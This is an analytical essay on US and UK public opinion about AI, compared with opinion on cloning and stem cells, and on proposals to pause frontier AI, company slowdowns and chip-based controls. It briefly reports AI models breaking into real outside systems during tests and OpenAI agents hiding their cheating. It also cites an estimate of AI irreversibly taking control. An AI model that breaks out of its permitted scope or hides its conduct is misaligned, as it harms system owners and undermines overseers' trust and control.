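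Acceptance of stem cell research fell from 63 to 59 percent between 2025 and 2026, but the share who called it wrong stayed at 29 percent. The drop is small enough to be chance, and it was mostly matched by a rise in the share with no opinion.

Answers also depended on the purpose of the research. Gallup's *Cloning Humans Turn Off Most Americans* (2002) reports that in May 2002, 90 percent of Americans opposed cloning to produce a child, but only 61 percent opposed cloning embryos for medical research, and 59 percent favoured cloning organs for transplants. So at least 29 percent opposed cloning a child without opposing research cloning. The coalition against cloning split along the same line in Congress.

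Wide disapproval has had much less effect where a product had buyers. In 2002, 82 percent of Americans opposed cloning pets, and in 2026, 64 percent said cloning animals was wrong. Companies still clone dogs and horses openly because the people who disapprove are not the customers.

### What the AI polls ask

Most polls about AI measure worry. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) describes an AP-NORC poll in which 64 percent of adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8 percent too slowly. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found much the same in February. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a September poll in which 73 percent were concerned that future systems could threaten human survival, including 38 percent who were very concerned.

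People can fear something without blaming anybody for it, so these figures don't measure moral backlash. Quinnipiac came closer to measuring blame when it asked about the heads of AI companies. It found that 45 percent of Americans had no trust in them and 29 percent had not much, but this is distrust of particular people. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52 percent chose humans using AI to do harm and 33 percent chose AI agents acting on their own.

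Support for regulation is even broader. In the same poll, 86 percent wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that voters chose mandatory standards over every alternative offered. But people also want standards for aircraft and medicines, which hardly anyone thinks are wrong to make.

How many people say they want to stop AI depends on the options a poll gives them. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for a pause, just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause until safety is proven. Quinnipiac offered four options for the pace of development, and only 30 percent chose stopping powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, while 47 percent preferred slowing down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also found that Americans want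 to slow AI, not stop it. A yes-or-no question about a pause counts many people who would prefer something milder.

The AI question closest to the one about cloning a child is whether companies should build superintelligence. Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reports that over half of American voters oppose it. That is far from near-consensus, and a voter who opposes superintelligence because it is dangerous could drop the objection if it were made safe.

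Few polls measure whether people think AI is wrong in itself. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 2,519 adults from October 2025 that did. In it, 26.5 percent agreed at least somewhat that creating AI is wrong regardless of the potential benefits, including 7 percent who agreed strongly. Only 24 percent thought creating AI was a matter of right and wrong at all. Yet 59 percent expected the use of AI in science and technology to cross boundaries that should never be crossed. Many people seem to expect AI's makers to do wrong things with it, even though they don't think creating it is wrong.

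Earlier that year, Verasight's *Most Americans land in the middle on whether AI is moral* asked 1,000 people to rate AI on a seven-point scale from extremely immoral to extremely moral. The largest group chose the midpoint, and half of those who rated it on the immoral side chose the mildest option.

| Subject of the question | Accept it | Call it wrong | Neither, or no opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
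| Cloning humans (Gallup, 2026) | 9% | 86% | 5% |
| Research on embryonic stem cells (Gallup, 2026) | 59% | 29% | 12% |
| AI, on a moral scale (Verasight, 2025) | 25% | 36% | 39% |
| Creating AI, whatever the benefits (Eom and colleagues, 2025) | 50% | 26% | 24% |

The questions differ too much for an exact comparison, but opinion on AI is clearly much closer to opinion on stem cells than to opinion on cloning people. Opinion on AI may have become more negative since these surveys. Gallup (2026) found that Americans' attitudes towards AI had worsened after improving for two years. According to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*, nearly four in ten now think it does more harm than good, up from 31 percent a year earlier.

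### How researchers test for conviction

People who call a practice wrong might still accept it if the benefits were large enough, and psychologists try to identify those who wouldn't. Scott, Inbar and Rozin (2016), in *Absolute Opposition to Genetically Modified Food*, asked Americans whether they opposed the genetic engineering of plants and animals, and whether it should be prohibited "no matter how great the benefits and minor the risks". They counted anyone who said yes to both as an absolute opponent. They tested for the same attitude with two further statements, that allowing a little is as wrong as allowing twice as much, and that the practice would be wrong even in a country where everyone accepted it.

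Of the 803 people who gave consistent answers, 64 percent opposed genetic engineering, and 71 percent of these opponents, or 46 percent of the whole sample, were absolute. Absolute opponents were more disgusted than other opponents by stories of people eating modified food. But 72 percent of people were absolute opponents of fishing that kills dolphins, and anger distinguished them from milder opponents better than disgust did. So even if Matthew Barnett is right to doubt that software can disgust people, they could still be angry enough to reject AI outright.

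Some critics think the questions measure something other than conviction. *No Absolutism Here* (Gray and Schein, 2016) argues that perceived harm predicted the moral judgments of supposed absolutists about 30 times better than disgust did, a figure the original researchers rejected. The blog post *No, psychologists haven't shown that GMO opponents don't care about evidence* (2016) raises a problem at least as serious for AI. People might reject a technology "no matter the benefits" because they think the benefits go to a few corporations while others bear the risks, or because industry controls the decisions. A fairer distribution or a more democratic process might change their minds, but the survey would still count them as absolutists. Americans have little trust in the leaders of AI companies, so many opponents of AI could be objecting for these reasons.

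People's professed moral convictions are also a poor guide to what the law will be. In *Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food*, Inbar, Scott and Rozin (2025) surveyed 1,599 people and found that 81 percent of American opponents, 87 percent of German ones and 93 percent of French ones opposed the food regardless of the consequences. Yet Americans have eaten genetically modified food since the 1990s, while the European Union heavily restricts the crops.

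### Conviction about AI

The psychologist Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello and her colleagues applied these tests to AI in *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*. They asked American samples about several applications, including AI art, chatbots, legal tools and romantic companions. The share who opposed an application outright ranged from 6 to 44 percent. Most of these opponents said they would not change their minds whatever the consequences, and people who saw one application as a moral issue tended to see the others that way too. Some people therefore object to AI on principle, but they were a minority for every application, and a smaller share than the 46 percent who rejected genetic engineering absolutely.

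When these researchers invited some of the participants back 75 or 573 days later for a task in which AI would help them, each additional standard deviation of moral disapproval was associated with 42 percent less use of AI. This is better evidence of conviction than a survey answer, because refusing help put participants at a disadvantage. But it shows only that people who disapprove of AI avoid it themselves. Geoffrey Miller's theory depends on their disapproval changing the behaviour of other people, especially those who build AI for a living.

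The study also found that people with moral objections usually gave practical reasons for them. This complicates research such as *Why (not) use AI?* (2025), which sorts people's written reasons by whether they weigh costs and benefits or apply a rule. Some people who write about errors and energy use would still oppose AI if it made no errors and used no energy.

Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard found people much more willing to bargain when they asked about jobs. They had 2,357 adults rate occupations from a list of 940, first with AI as it was and then with an imagined AI that did the work better and more cheaply than people. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*, respondents supported automating 30 percent of the occupations in the first case and 58 percent in the second. They opposed automating a small group of occupations,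 including clergy, childcare workers and therapists, however good the AI was.

De Mello asked how firmly opponents of AI hold their views, while Friis and Riley at Harvard asked how much AI use the whole public would accept, which is why the Harvard results look more optimistic. Both can be right if a minority firmly opposes AI and the majority is flexible. Better technology has not softened opinion on cloning in the same way, since about the same share of Americans call human cloning wrong as in 2001.

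People's objections to AI also vary with its use. *What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable?* (2025) had 587 people judge 100 applications and found that perceived risk, benefit, dishonesty, unnaturalness and reduced accountability together explained over 90 percent of the differences in how acceptable the applications were. Of these, unnaturalness most resembles the objection to cloning. Developers could address most of the others by making a system safer, more useful or more honest about being a machine.

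These studies all concern uses of AI, but a pause would apply to the training of frontier models, a process the public rarely sees. A parent who would never allow an AI therapist may have no opinion about how large training runs should be.

### Jobs, companions and escaped agents

Miller expected trouble over jobs, sex and violence to turn an old fear of artificial beings into condemnation of AI research. By late 2026 all three kinds of trouble had occurred to some extent, though not quite as he described.

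The evidence on jobs is mixed. Fortune's *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company's AI* (2026) reports an analysis by the economist Torsten Slok, which used records of how people use Anthropic's Claude to identify the occupations most exposed to AI. Pay in these occupations was growing more slowly, but employment had not changed. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, found employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs 19 percent below that of their peers. Americans expect much worse than either finding, with nearly eight in ten thinking AI will reduce the number of jobs over the next decade. Nearly a third of workers told a survey they had sabotaged their employer's AI plans. These workers are angry, but many are probably defending their pay, and a share of the gains might satisfy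 them.

Miller expected pornography and made-to-order partners to cause the outrage over sex, but harm to children did more to bring AI companions into the courts. Character.AI, a companion service once worth more than $1 billion, faced lawsuits over the deaths of underage users and announced its bankruptcy in October 2026, as Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. In early December a buyer bid over $32 million for the platform, which the company says will keep running without accounts for under-18s. Public anger may have hurt one company, but it did not turn people against the laboratories that make general-purpose models.

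The third trigger came from AI systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) described four cases in which Anthropic's models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Similar incidents had already happened at OpenAI, and Meta and Google confirmed others. Nobody was injured, so these events were much milder than the drone attacks Miller imagined, but they were closer to what people who fear superintelligence have warned about.

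The incidents seem to have moved politicians more than the public. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 53 percent said AI will do more harm than good in people's daily lives, nearly the same share as in March, before most of the incidents became known. But in September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed to ban superintelligence and halt advanced AI until a regulator exists. According to the progressive news site Common Dreams, more than two-thirds of likely voters supported their proposal.

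### Use, money and recruits

If stigma were changing behaviour, fewer people would be using AI, or at least admitting to it. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that 72 percent of American adults have used at least one major AI tool, up from 50 percent in November 2024. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* reports 1.2 billion weekly users worldwide. If 72 percent of Americans have used AI and 73 percent are concerned that it could threaten human survival, at least 45 percent must be in both groups.

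Someone can use a chatbot to write letters and still want superintelligence banned without being a hypocrite, just as in 2002 many people accepted stem cell research and rejected cloned children. But AI researchers are harder to treat as pariahs, because hundreds of millions of people find their work useful every week.

A milder kind of embarrassment does affect people at work. In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2026) hired 450 remote workers to sort images with AI recommendations and told them that an evaluator's feedback could earn them a longer contract. They followed the AI's advice less often when the evaluator could see them doing so, and their performance suffered. These workers may have worried about looking lazy or easy to replace, rather than immoral. Still, the experiment shows that people will rely less on a useful tool to protect their reputation, even with a single stranger.

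Money is still flowing into the industry. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reports a Goldman Sachs estimate that building data centres has raised construction employment 319,000 above its trend. Companies are also still pursuing talent, as Meta's billion-dollar offer to one researcher showed. A stigmatised industry might also have to pay more to attract people, but Meta was competing with other AI companies, not with more respectable careers.

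Recruitment could bring change, though slowly. Young adults are the most hostile to AI, and nearly half of Americans aged 18 to 29 think it does more harm than good. Eom and colleagues found that 57 percent of people aged 18 to 25 thought AI very or extremely risky for society, compared with 44 percent of people over 65. AI companies will need to hire from this generation. If its best students came to regard the work as shameful, the loss would affect companies over years, while their current researchers carried on.

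### Who opposes AI

People who want limits on AI come from groups that seldom agree. Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, both signed the October 2025 call to ban superintelligence, which Max Tegmark was defending when he brought up cloning. So did Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who has advised the Vatican on AI. A few months earlier, the US Senate had voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws.

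Workers and their unions are mainly concerned about jobs. The Teamsters, a union that represents many truck drivers, have campaigned for laws requiring a human driver in self-driving trucks. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern was losing jobs to AI, including his own.

Religious opponents are the part of the coalition most like the movement against embryo research, and they include some of the same institutions. The Washington Stand's *Americans' Approval of Artificial Intelligence Is Plummeting* (2026), from a conservative Christian outlet, treats the possibility that AI will destroy humanity as a serious subject of debate. Pope Leo XIV said in May 2025 that he had chosen his name partly because of the challenge AI poses to human dignity and work. But while the Catholic Church teaches that destroying an embryo is always wrong, its January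 2025 doctrinal note on AI, *Antiqua et Nova*, does not condemn building AI. The note treats technology as a legitimate product of human intelligence and asks people to use it responsibly.

The parties may be starting to divide over AI. In October 2025 Eom and colleagues found that 84 percent of Republicans and 85 percent of Democrats thought AI was at least somewhat risky for society, and in June 2026 the AI Policy Institute called partisan differences on its questions negligible. But in October's AP-NORC poll, about three-quarters of Democrats and only half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. That gap is almost as wide as the one over stem cells in 2012. President Trump opposes a slowdown because he fears China would gain an advantage, and some Republican voters may be following him. Part of the gap may also come from the wording of the questions, since a person can think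 AI is risky and still want to build it before China does.

### Where the coalition could split

The coalition against cloning agreed in opposing the cloning of children but broke up over research cloning, which many hoped would lead to cures. The opposition to AI has a similar weakness. CBS News found that Americans were optimistic about scientific advances from AI but worried about their jobs. Patients' groups could support a ban on superintelligence, then turn against it if its wording threatened a system that designs drugs.

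The proposal from Sanders and Casar could run into this problem because, like the American bills against all human cloning, it combines two restrictions: a permanent ban on superintelligence and a temporary halt to advanced AI. The poll that found two-thirds support covered the whole package, so it doesn't show how many people support only the ban.

But opponents of AI should find it easier to compromise. Opponents of embryo research could not support a ban that covered only cloned pregnancies without seeming to approve the destruction of cloned embryos. A law that banned superintelligence but allowed today's models would require nothing that most opponents of AI think is wrong. Only the quarter of Americans who think it wrong to create AI at all might see the law as approving something evil, and many of them would probably vote for it anyway as a first step.

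Compromise could also weaken the coalition, because its members want different things and companies or governments could satisfy some of them separately. Hollywood's writers ended their 2023 strike with a contract that limits studios' use of AI but doesn't forbid it. Parents might be content with age limits on companion services, and the 47 percent of Americans who want AI to slow down might be content with safety standards. Heads of AI companies have also called for a slowdown to let regulation catch up, which makes it harder for campaigners to present them as villains. If each group settled for the rule it cared about most, the people who want frontier AI stopped would have far fewer allies than they now appear to have in polls.

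## What a pause by one company or one country would do

By early December 2026, American and British legislators had proposed at least five bills to stop frontier AI or set safety standards for it, and the heads of two leading companies had proposed plans to slow down. Most of these measures would bind only one company or one country. Their effect would depend on how well everyone else could carry on without the developers that stopped.

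### A ban that may cover existing models

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September. It would permanently ban AI systems that outperform people in most cognitive domains or tasks, and systems that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). It would also pause work on any system trained with 10^25 or more operations. That threshold is a tenth of the one in President Biden's 2023 reporting rule, so the pause would almost certainly cover every leading developer.

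The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. An administration eager for AI could therefore shorten the pause by staffing the department quickly, while opponents of AI in Congress could prolong it by denying the department money. NIH also called its pause on new stem cell lines temporary, but ten months later it had not announced an end.

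In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an early September summary of their bill, Sanders and Casar propose up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. They compare the prison term to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The 20-year maximum is twice Britain's maximum for placing a cloned embryo in a woman. They also want the United States to seek international agreements and use export controls to keep other countries from building superintelligence.

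The most common objection is that the bill would outlaw AI that people already use. Del Schlangen argued in Reason, a libertarian magazine, that the problem is a clause on "precursor" traits, defined as those that "could lead to" superintelligence. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any of the six listed traits. One is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. When the sponsors announced the bill, they said that today's models can already automate such research and can get around restrictions to hack into computers, which is another listed trait. By their own description, then, the bill would permanently ban current frontier models, not just pause the development of new ones. Schlangen adds that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

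Other traits on the list may describe existing systems. One is the capacity to deceive people, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July tried to hide their cheating. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs, but a general-purpose model that helps discover drugs may well have one of the forbidden traits.

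Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, had predicted this difficulty in his November 2025 debate with Max Tegmark, published as Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*. He imagined a system that had solved the outstanding problems of mathematics, sped up science and AI research, and outperformed everyone at coding and legal reasoning. He expected such a system by about 2030 and thought it might pose none of the dangers Tegmark feared, but would be banned under almost any legal definition of superintelligence. Such a system no longer seems remote. A year later Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that AI was surpassing human capabilities "in domain after domain".

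Tegmark replied that a law need not define superintelligence. It could instead require a company to show independent experts that its system would not teach terrorists to make biological weapons and would stay under human control. He compared this to thalidomide, a drug that caused babies to be born without limbs. Regulators responded by requiring trials that would reveal any serious side effect, rather than by banning drugs with that one effect. Ball pointed out that this was licensing rather than a ban. He also noted that aviation regulators check that a plane's parts meet known standards, rather than asking the manufacturer to prove that it will never crash. Nobody yet has comparable standards for the parts of an AI model.

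The dispute over the precursor clause closely resembles the American fight over research cloning. Some legislators wanted to ban cloned embryos as well as cloned children, partly because anyone who had a cloned embryo could try to start a pregnancy with it. Sanders and Casar reason similarly that someone could use a model that can automate AI research to build superintelligence. The argument is sound as far as it goes, but the broader cloning ban never passed the Senate. Supporters of research cloning had patients' hopes on their side, and today's AI users far outnumber those patients.

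Casar may be moving towards a narrower law. He said in November that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs better AI, might win some Republican votes. This resembles British law on cloning, which allows cloned embryos in the laboratory but forbids anyone to transfer one to a uterus. Transferring an embryo is a single act, but a company can hand over its research to AI a little at a time. Amodei points out that AI companies have for years used models to write routine code and make their chips run more efficiently. Legislators would have to decide how much of this to allow.

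### The other bills

On 8 September, the British Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit developing, deploying or operating superintelligence. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it. They also want Britain to use its presidency of the G20 group of large economies to pursue an international agreement. The government said the bill was not the right approach.

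Without the government's help, a bill like Sobel's has little chance. Enoch Powell's 1985 bill against embryo research had a majority of 172 in the Commons and still ran out of parliamentary time. If Sobel's bill passed, it would apply to Google DeepMind, which is based in London, but Google could train its models in the United States.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three other proposals in Congress that would regulate frontier AI without banning superintelligence. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws.

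| Proposal | Who would test the models | What the government could do |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | Independent organisations | Block dangerous models, but set no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Independent organisations | Refuse the approval that an advanced model would need before release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft by Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Set binding standards, block releases and limit how fast capabilities grow |

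Of the three bills, the SAFE AI Act comes closest to a pause, and it is the only one with a Republican sponsor. Its regulator could limit the growth of a company's capabilities or the resources it puts into new models, and could require enough human oversight to rule out fully automated AI research. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months.

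The Sanders-Casar bill has the least chance of becoming law. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considers it unlikely to pass a Republican Congress that has struggled to agree on much milder rules. Democrats will control Congress from January, but President Trump, who told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, could veto anything they pass. MONITOR might have a better chance, since Hashim and colleagues say it would in effect formalise what Trump's administration already does.

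The bill has support that Bush's stem cell rule lacked. AI company employees endorsed it, including a researcher on OpenAI's safety team and an engineer at Google DeepMind. Staff who agree with a ban are more likely to report an employer that breaks it, and Geoffrey Miller thought such reports would be an important means of enforcement.

### What the companies have offered

Some developers have slowed down without a law requiring it. Sam Altman said that the Hugging Face break-in forced OpenAI to pause model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, mainly to improve alignment and the security around its model weights. No incident had prompted the delay. Pretraining is the long first stage of training,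 in which a model learns to predict text, and the weights are the numbers that make up the finished model.

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favours a much longer slowdown, estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he suspects this is slightly too low. Anthropic is holding back one training run while its researchers continue to run experiments, and its competitors are not holding back at all.

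Amodei and Lifland can both be right because they are measuring different things. The delay might shorten Anthropic's lead over a competitor by most of six weeks, while giving everyone else only two or three more days to prepare. A company has little reason to make that trade often unless its competitors do the same.

As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to develop better ones. Lifland expects this to have a larger effect than the six-week delay, which happens only once, because the wait applies to every new model. He estimates that if the practice lasted throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, it would postpone full automation of that research by about two weeks and of nearly all white-collar work by about four. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei asks for laws that include a waiting period of this kind and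 suggests starting with 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that this would postpone full automation of AI research by about two months and of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. All of these estimates are medians with wide margins, from a model that depends on the group's own assumptions about how fast AI will speed up its own development.

Outsiders cannot easily check a voluntary delay. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one model and would have spent the next few weeks on later stages anyway. Anthropic has begun to work with outside evaluators who have roughly an employee's access, and they could answer that question if they were free to publish what they saw. Former OpenAI employee Steven Adler, commenting on earlier slowdowns, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead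 of ad hoc decisions.

Amodei considers a complete halt "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and people would lose its benefits. Roger Dearnaley, another reader of the post, illustrated the logic with rough figures. Suppose a company thinks things have an 80 percent chance of going well if it leads, but only 60 percent if a competitor does. If it stopped alone, it would make a bad outcome more likely. The weakness of this argument is that any company can make it. If each one considers itself the most careful, none of them stops, and the risk is higher than if all had stopped together.

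OpenAI has proposed a way for the companies to act together. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argue in *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that developers would have to put safeguards in place before each step up in capability. OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. A model with a perplexity of ten is, on average, as uncertain about the next word or part of a word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options.

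However, a limit on perplexity could push companies towards reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving rewards. This can make a model much better at programming without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so a company could comply with the limit while its models became more dangerous.

### How much time the gap buys

Leading developers would gain little time by stopping if others were close behind. In the passage StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei writes that leading American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

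Suppose that Chinese developers are only three months behind American ones, and that they continue at their present speed after the United States halts frontier training. They would reach the level at which the Americans stopped in three months, and every later level three months after American companies would have reached it. Extending the American pause would not lengthen that delay. If the gap were a year, the delay would be a year. On these assumptions, a country that pauses for longer than its lead falls behind without delaying new abilities any further.

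The same reasoning applies to a company, but over shorter times. If the leading developer stopped, the next one would take its place within a few months, perhaps within weeks. This is presumably why Anthropic has said that a pause would require the leading laboratories to take part and to show credibly that they had slowed, as reported in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*.

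A pause of a few months could still be useful. Safety researchers could study the most capable existing models without having to start again every few weeks, and regulators could hire staff. But most of the SAFE AI Act would take 18 months to come into force. If Congress ordered a halt to gain time for writing the rules, others could overtake the United States before those rules applied, even if it had a 12-month lead.

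In cybersecurity, the effect of a pause would depend on how long it lasted. Some models are closed, so people can use them only through the developer, while anyone can download an open-weight model. As long as the best closed models are ahead, software companies can use them to find and fix flaws before attackers can download anything as capable. Attackers can misuse closed models too, but the developers can watch for this and cut them off. A pause would give defenders more time to fix the flaws that today's models can find. But if it lasted long enough for open-weight models to catch up, defenders would lose their head start, and attackers would get each new generation as soon as they did.

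All of these calculations assume that followers would keep their speed if the leaders stopped. The gap can't show whether they would, because Amodei's estimate comes from a time when the leaders were working. Followers can train their models on the outputs of stronger ones (distillation), copy published methods, or steal unpublished ones. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that a purely American slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have less capable models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. Dearnaley suspects that Chinese companies have already begun to fall behind because Anthropic and OpenAI have made distillation harder. If followers depend heavily on leaders, a pause would gain much more time than the length of the gap.

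A pause by American companies could instead help their competitors. If American companies stopped improving their models, their customers and some of their researchers might move to those competitors, which would then have more money and talent. A government that saw a chance to lead might add to both. Embryo research offers evidence for both possibilities but does not settle which is stronger. Some researchers abroad said American reluctance gave them an opening, but laboratories all over the world kept using the H9 stem cell line from Wisconsin, so many of them still depended on earlier American work.

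Public comparisons also leave out models that developers have not released. The leading American companies have stronger models than the ones they sell, and Chinese companies may too. If the gap between unreleased models is wider than the gap between released ones, the American lead is longer than it looks. Benchmarks may also understate the gap if developers trained the weaker models with those tests in mind.

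Even supporters of an American pause mostly regard it as a first step. Lifland wants the United States to halt AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, he would have American companies resume, but only as fast as they needed to stay ahead. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, and the American lead is much shorter than that. *How to pace the US frontier*, a paper from his group, gives an illustrative example in which developing AI at full speed carries a 75 percent chance that AI irreversibly takes control. American rules that kept the country ahead of China would reduce this to about 40 percent, which is a great improvement but still not safe.

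Pausing first would also weaken a country's bargaining position. If the United States had already stopped, China could get much of what it wanted by delaying the talks for a few months while its companies caught up. The United States could reduce the incentive to delay by announcing in advance that its pause would end by a certain date if there was no agreement. Casar says some people in the industry oppose any mandatory domestic pause unless an international agreement comes with it.

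### The closest precedents in embryo research

If the Sanders-Casar bill became law, its nearest precedent would be Germany's ban on making embryonic stem cells. Like that ban, it would apply regardless of who funded the work, with penalties heavy enough to make companies comply. German scientists published relatively little on embryonic stem cells, but the research continued in countries with looser laws. An American ban would remove a much larger part of its field, so it would affect the rest of the world more, at least until other countries caught up. For now, the bill seems much more likely to fail, like the American bills to ban all human cloning, whose sponsors refused to accept a narrower ban and got no federal law.

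The American rules could be milder. The AI Futures Project suggests requiring companies to spend all their computing power on serving customers with existing models. Companies would keep earning money and could prepare data for later training, but they could not train new models. President Bush's cut-off date similarly left scientists with existing stem cell lines, and many laboratories were content with them for years. AI customers would probably be less patient, because they could switch to a better foreign model in an afternoon.

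MONITOR and the SAFE AI Act resemble Britain's licensing of embryo research. The main difference is that only Parliament can change Britain's 14-day limit, while the SAFE AI Act would let the regulator set and change the limit on growth. That suits a technology that moves faster than Congress, but it would also let a new administration relax the limit without a vote, as American presidents have repeatedly done with the rules on fetal tissue.

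The companies' voluntary restraint has a hopeful precedent. In 1985 British scientists set up their own licensing body, and five years later Parliament made its 14-day limit compulsory. Amodei describes Anthropic's steps as a first move towards following rules that he wants Congress to pass. But the scientists gave up nothing by accepting their limit, whereas Anthropic loses some of its lead each time it waits, and a competitor that doesn't wait can take its customers.

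OpenAI's proposal most resembles the 14-day limit, since both rely on a number that an inspector could check. It would also have a similar loophole, because a company could build a very capable model whose perplexity stayed within bounds, just as embryo-like structures made from stem cells fell outside the 14-day limit. But OpenAI expects its limits to rise as safeguards improve, whereas British scientists worked under the same number for decades. People might trust a limit less if they knew from the start that it would rise, although an honest timetable could avoid the disappointment that British supporters of a 28-day limit now risk causing.

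None of these proposals resembles the 2001 funding limit. Such a limit would barely affect Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, because they pay for their models with revenue and investors' money. The Sanders-Casar bill would instead make it illegal for anyone to fund a forbidden system, including private donors like those who funded Harvard's stem cell work. A ban on private funding can work only as well as the government can detect large training runs, however they are funded.

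## Whether limits on computing hardware would hold

To detect a large training run, a government mostly has to find the chips. Plans for an international halt to frontier AI therefore focus on hardware, and their supporters think chips are much easier to control than anything embryo researchers used.

### Eggs, embryos and chips

Cloning a human embryo takes eggs, a microscope, an incubator and skilled hands, all of which a large fertility clinic has. Eggs are scarce because collecting them takes weeks of hormone injections and a minor operation, and California's rule against paying donors made them scarcer there. But women everywhere can donate eggs, and no inspector can tell from outside what a clinic does with them. The scarcity also mattered much less once scientists could use reprogramming to make cells that matched a patient without any eggs.

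Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips working together for weeks or months, in buildings that use as much electricity as a town. Sastry, Heim and Belfield (2024) argue that this makes compute a better point of control than data or algorithms, because governments can detect it, deny people access to it and measure it. Scientific advisers to the UN make a similar case in *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), noting that inspectors could check a computer's speed, its memory and its connections to other machines.

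Chips also can't reproduce. A stem cell line keeps multiplying, and anyone with a model file can copy it, but smugglers have to move every additional chip.

### Where the chips come from

Nvidia, an American company, designs most AI chips, but TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all advanced processors, whoever designs them. TSMC prints the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet machines that only ASML in the Netherlands builds. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) identifies two more bottlenecks. Three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and TSMC does most of the work of joining that memory to the processor. In a 2025 talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Aaron Scher estimated that about three factories make all the processors for these chips, though he said this was hard to confirm. Inspectors at those factories could record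 every chip that left.

Ownership is concentrated too. *Hyperscalers control most compute*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that five American companies owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google alone had a quarter of the total, equivalent to about 5 million of Nvidia's 2022 H100 chips.

The electricity that AI chips use is hard to hide. One H100 uses about as much power as an average home, according to Scher. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that the world's AI chips needed over 10 gigawatts in January, roughly twice the consumption of New York City. According to Miotti's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists used free satellite images to follow the construction of a large data centre in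 the United Arab Emirates.

### What the treaty drafts would require

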